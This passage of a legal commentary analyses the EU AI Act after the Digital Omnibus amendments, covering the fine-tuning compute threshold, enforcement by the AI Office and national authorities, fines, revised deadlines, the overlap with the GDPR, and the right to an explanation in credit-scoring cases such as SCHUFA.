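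Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, and approved it on 1 August, as Méndez reports in an alert from Feiler's firm. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. Signing earns a company trust, but the code, unlike a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of conformity.

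### When fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a model

Few companies train large models, but many fine-tune existing ones by training them further on their own data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. The Act's recitals mention only that fine-tuning can produce new models and that the duties should be limited to the modification.

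The European Commission treats the company as a new provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 70 billion parameters, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A law firm that fine-tunes the whole model on 2 billion tokens of contracts uses about 8.4 × 10^20, or one 2,500th of that. The firm would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach it.

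A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute uses a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute is about 63 times lower than the threshold based on the original compute, and the company would cross it by training on about 79 billion tokens.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must meet all the duties in Article 55.

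The main objection is that compute measures the effort of a modification rather than its effect. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can remove a model's trained refusals to help with malware, with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Training on trillions of tokens of ordinary web text might change the model much less. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The test in product law, on which the Commission also relies, is whether somebody has changed a product's performance, purpose or type, regardless of how much work the change took.

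In the Commission's defence, a company can calculate compute far more easily than it can measure a change in capabilities. The compute threshold is also only indicative, although Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a general presumption, subject to case-by-case assessment. When a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and mitigating that risk, and the Commission's reasoning implies that the provider should foresee such modifications. This works for a provider that controls the model's weights and can refuse a customer's fine-tuning job, but it works badly for one that has published the weights and can't recall them. The threshold is therefore reasonable for documentation and copyright, where the amount of new data matters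 most, but it is a weak test of danger.

Teichmann still described the fine-tuning threshold as a grey area in June 2026, and included conformity assessment among the duties that a fine-tuner might face. Conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning uses. A bank that fine-tunes a language model on its loan files to score applicants will almost certainly stay below the compute threshold for models, but it is still the provider of a high-risk system and must comply with Articles 9 to 17.

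## Enforcement, deadlines and the overlap with data protection law

A bank that fine-tunes a language model to score loan applicants will normally answer to its national financial supervisor for that system, while the company that trained the original model answers to the EU's AI Office. Both may also answer to a data protection authority, which is often the most useful of the three to rejected applicants.

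### Who supervises whom

Member states enforce the Act against most AI systems. Each must designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which vets outside assessors. When a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, Article 74(6) makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority by default.

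The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's remit beyond models, giving it exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office now supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while a national authority supervises a legal research tool that another firm builds on the same model.

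National authorities remain responsible for AI systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, and for most deployers. For example, a national authority supervises an employer who uses the chatbot to detect anger in employees' voices, even though the chatbot's provider is supervised at EU level.

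AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. Central supervision makes sense for a few global developers, but only if the Office has enough people. Article 64 now requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but its funding still depends on the EU's normal budget procedure.

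### Supervision in Austria and Germany

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Austria, where Feiler practises, missed the deadline. In July 2026 the opposition Green party complained that the government had neither named an authority nor presented a bill (Grüne, 2026). In *KI-Strategie Österreich*, the AI consultant Januschewsky (2026) found no market surveillance authority in November either.

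Austrian companies must label deepfakes and disclose their use of chatbots, but no designated Austrian authority checks whether they do. The government does not dispute this gap. News.at's *Pröll* (2026) reports that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, said on 21 November that he hoped to have an AI complaints body by the end of the year. He said the coalition parties had disagreed about its basic structure and that he wanted to avoid overlapping authorities.

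Germany named the Bundesnetzagentur as its AI Act supervisory authority in the summer of 2026, about a year late. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more to companies that use AI. That seems right for now, since most such companies process personal data and the GDPR already applies in full.

No authority seems to have announced a fine under the Act by early December 2026. This is expected for high-risk systems, because the duties for them do not apply yet. The lack of fines is harder to excuse for the original bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025 and have carried fines since August 2025.

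### How large a fine can be

Article 99 sets three tiers of fines. The maximum for most companies is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized enterprises it is whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, except when the fine is for a banned practice.

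| Breach | Ceiling | Large company, turnover €2 billion | Small mid-cap, turnover €120 million | Small company, turnover €20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Main duties of providers and deployers, and Article 50 | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3.6 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1.2 million | €200,000 |

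Before the Omnibus, the mid-cap's maximum fine in the middle row was €15 million. Actual fines may be far lower, because authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the harm it caused and the company's cooperation.

Article 101 sets a separate ceiling, also €15 million or 3% of turnover, on fines for intentional or negligent breaches by providers of general-purpose models. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with €2 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day.

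The middle tier of fines doesn't cover the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 or the right to an explanation in Article 86, so member states must set their own penalties for breaches of those articles. But the AI Office may fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision. A company that refuses to explain a decision could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover if the AI Office supervises it, and much less if the case falls to a member state with mild penalties.

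### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, national authorities, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
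| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for marking by generative systems already on the market |
| Ban on intimate images without consent and on child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes, for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

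The legislature justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Governments that missed their own deadline therefore contributed to the delay. The reason is still fair, because a provider can hardly prepare an assessment against standards that don't exist.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the legislature postponed the deadlines without fixing what she sees as the Act's real defect, its excessive demands on high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, similarly argues that a later deadline doesn't reduce the extra cost of compliance, which the Commission puts at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Raposo is right that the core requirements in Articles 8 to 15 survive almost intact, though smaller companies gained simpler documentation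 and lower fines.

Under Article 111, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model was sold or otherwise placed on the market, so a vendor who sells one copy of a scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies after the duties start without having to comply. This gives vendors an incentive to release early and then change little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

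### What has changed since the 2025 commentary

Besides the new bans, the narrower definition of a safety component and the move of machinery, the amendments affect several provisions on which Feiler, Forgó and Nebel comment:

- Article 4 no longer requires companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff, only to take measures that support it.
- The rule on sensitive data in Article 10(5) has become a broader Article 4a.
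- Article 25 now specifies what the original provider owes a company that takes over its role, including documentation, known failure modes and access for testing.
- Article 27 allows a deployer to refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it.
- Article 75, which takes up about two pages in the table of contents from Globe Law and Business, has become five articles on the AI Office.
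- Articles 99, 111 and 113 contain new rules on fines, older systems and dates.

Articles 85, 86 and 101 have not changed, so the commentary on complaints, explanations and fines for model providers still covers the current text. Readers can check the rest against Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

### Sensitive data and bias

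A company that processes personal data with an AI system must comply with both the Act and the GDPR. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two narrow exceptions, one of which concerns bias.

Testing whether a scoring model disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, where the processing was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a keeps that exception and extends it to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. It also applies now, whereas Article 10(5) would have applied only once the postponed high-risk rules took effect.

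The company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate. It must secure and pseudonymise the sensitive data, record why it needs them, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A bank that tests its purchased scoring model for ethnic bias therefore can't send the test data to the vendor, even if only the vendor can repair the model.

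### Training on personal data

The GDPR also requires a legal basis for training a model on personal data. Developers that copy much of the public web cannot ask everybody named there for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted that legitimate interests could be a valid basis, depending on the case. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts.

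In a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, and to allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to streamline AI training but keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. None of this is law, because the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

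Supporters want a single answer for the whole EU instead of country-by-country litigation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, notes that the package's promised savings are €5 billion by 2029, though that figure also covers matters such as cookie rules.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that opens "massive loopholes for AI". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise thinks that the Council often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy. The underlying worry is about who has to act. With consent, the developer has to ask first. With legitimate interests, people have to object, and many will never learn that a training set contains their data.

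The amendment would largely confirm what authorities and at least one court already accept about training. Individuals could lose more from the Commission's proposed limits on access requests, which would let a company refuse a request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the package to weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A bank could raise the same objection against a refused borrower who wants an explanation in order to sue it.

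### The right to an explanation

Lawyers disagree most about what a company must tell someone it has turned down using an algorithm. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice has interpreted these provisions in two cases about credit scores.

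In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could claim not to know how the score was calculated.

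*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not, because she could not understand it.

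The Court also rejected a blanket defence of trade secrecy. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Austria's data protection law generally excluded access that would endanger trade secrets, and the Court found such a rule incompatible with the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act starts from a different place:

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
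|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores on which somebody else draws strongly | Those based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The controller, such as the bank or the credit agency | The deployer, such as the bank |
| What they must explain | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
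| Human review | Yes, where the contract or consent exception applies | No |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Set by each member state |

Suppose a bank requires a score of 600 for a €15,000 loan and its model gives an applicant 570. If the bank refuses automatically, she can ask which data it used, how they affected the score, and, for instance, whether €4,000 less credit card debt would have raised it to 600. She can't demand the source code, but she can insist that a person reconsider the refusal and listen to her objections. If an outside agency produced the score, she can also go to the agency.

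The bank may reply that a loan officer took the decision. After *SCHUFA*, that argument doesn't help the bank much if the officer almost never departs from the score. But if the officer weighed the whole file, Article 22 doesn't apply, and Article 86 is most useful in this situation. The "main elements of the decision" may include reasons unrelated to the model, such as a policy of not lending to people on probation at work.

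The applicant probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. A bank will argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that the legislature chose not to postpone the article. The bank probably has the better argument, because the annex takes effect through Article 6. Even after 2027, Article 111 may exempt an older scoring system that has not been changed.

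Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles applicants to an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not solely automated. It is therefore likely to be more useful to this applicant than Article 86, once her country has put it into national law.

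### The anti-money-laundering case

Feiler is defending a financial company against a demand of this kind in the case about its anti-money-laundering algorithm. Baker McKenzie doesn't name the client, the court or the legal basis of the claim, and it gives no date or outcome.

If such a claim rests on the GDPR, the claimant first has to show an automated decision, such as a blocked account. The company can answer that an analyst reviews every alert, and the court would then have to ask how often the analyst disagrees with the software. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company cannot defeat the claim by invoking trade secrecy alone.

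The company has a stronger argument based on the system's purpose, because an explanation that helps an honest customer correct an error may also help a launderer stay below the threshold next time. EU law also prohibits banks from telling customers that they have reported a suspicion, and the GDPR allows member states to restrict the right of access in order to prevent crime. Article 86 would rarely help the claimant, because these tools normally fall outside Annex III.

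### Whether product regulation protects individuals

These gaps are part of a wider dispute over the Act's design. In a 2025 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit criticise the use of product safety law to protect fundamental rights. An engineer can test whether a lift door stops before it hurts somebody, but no comparable test establishes how much discrimination is acceptable in a hiring tool. A standards body has no special authority to decide that.

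In their chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung object that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. Article 85 supports their point about redress. Anybody may complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. Under the GDPR, a person can go to court if the data protection authority doesn't deal with their complaint or report on it within three months.

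Defenders of the design reply that the Act was never meant to do this alone, and that liability law and private claims cover what it leaves out. The introduction to the 2025 commentary has a short section on both. The reply is convincing for physical harm. The new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for injury and damaged property without proof of fault. A patient harmed by a defective diagnostic system has a good claim.

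A borrower who is refused a loan and has to take a more expensive one elsewhere cannot claim damages under the Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The borrower can claim damages under the GDPR if she proves a breach and actual harm. Consumer groups and organisations such as noyb can also bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, under a provision that has applied since 27 July 2026.

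Those actions protect consumers, however, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is not acting as a consumer. She has to rely on discrimination law, which requires her to present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to justify itself. She will often have no such facts unless she can find out how the system ranked her.
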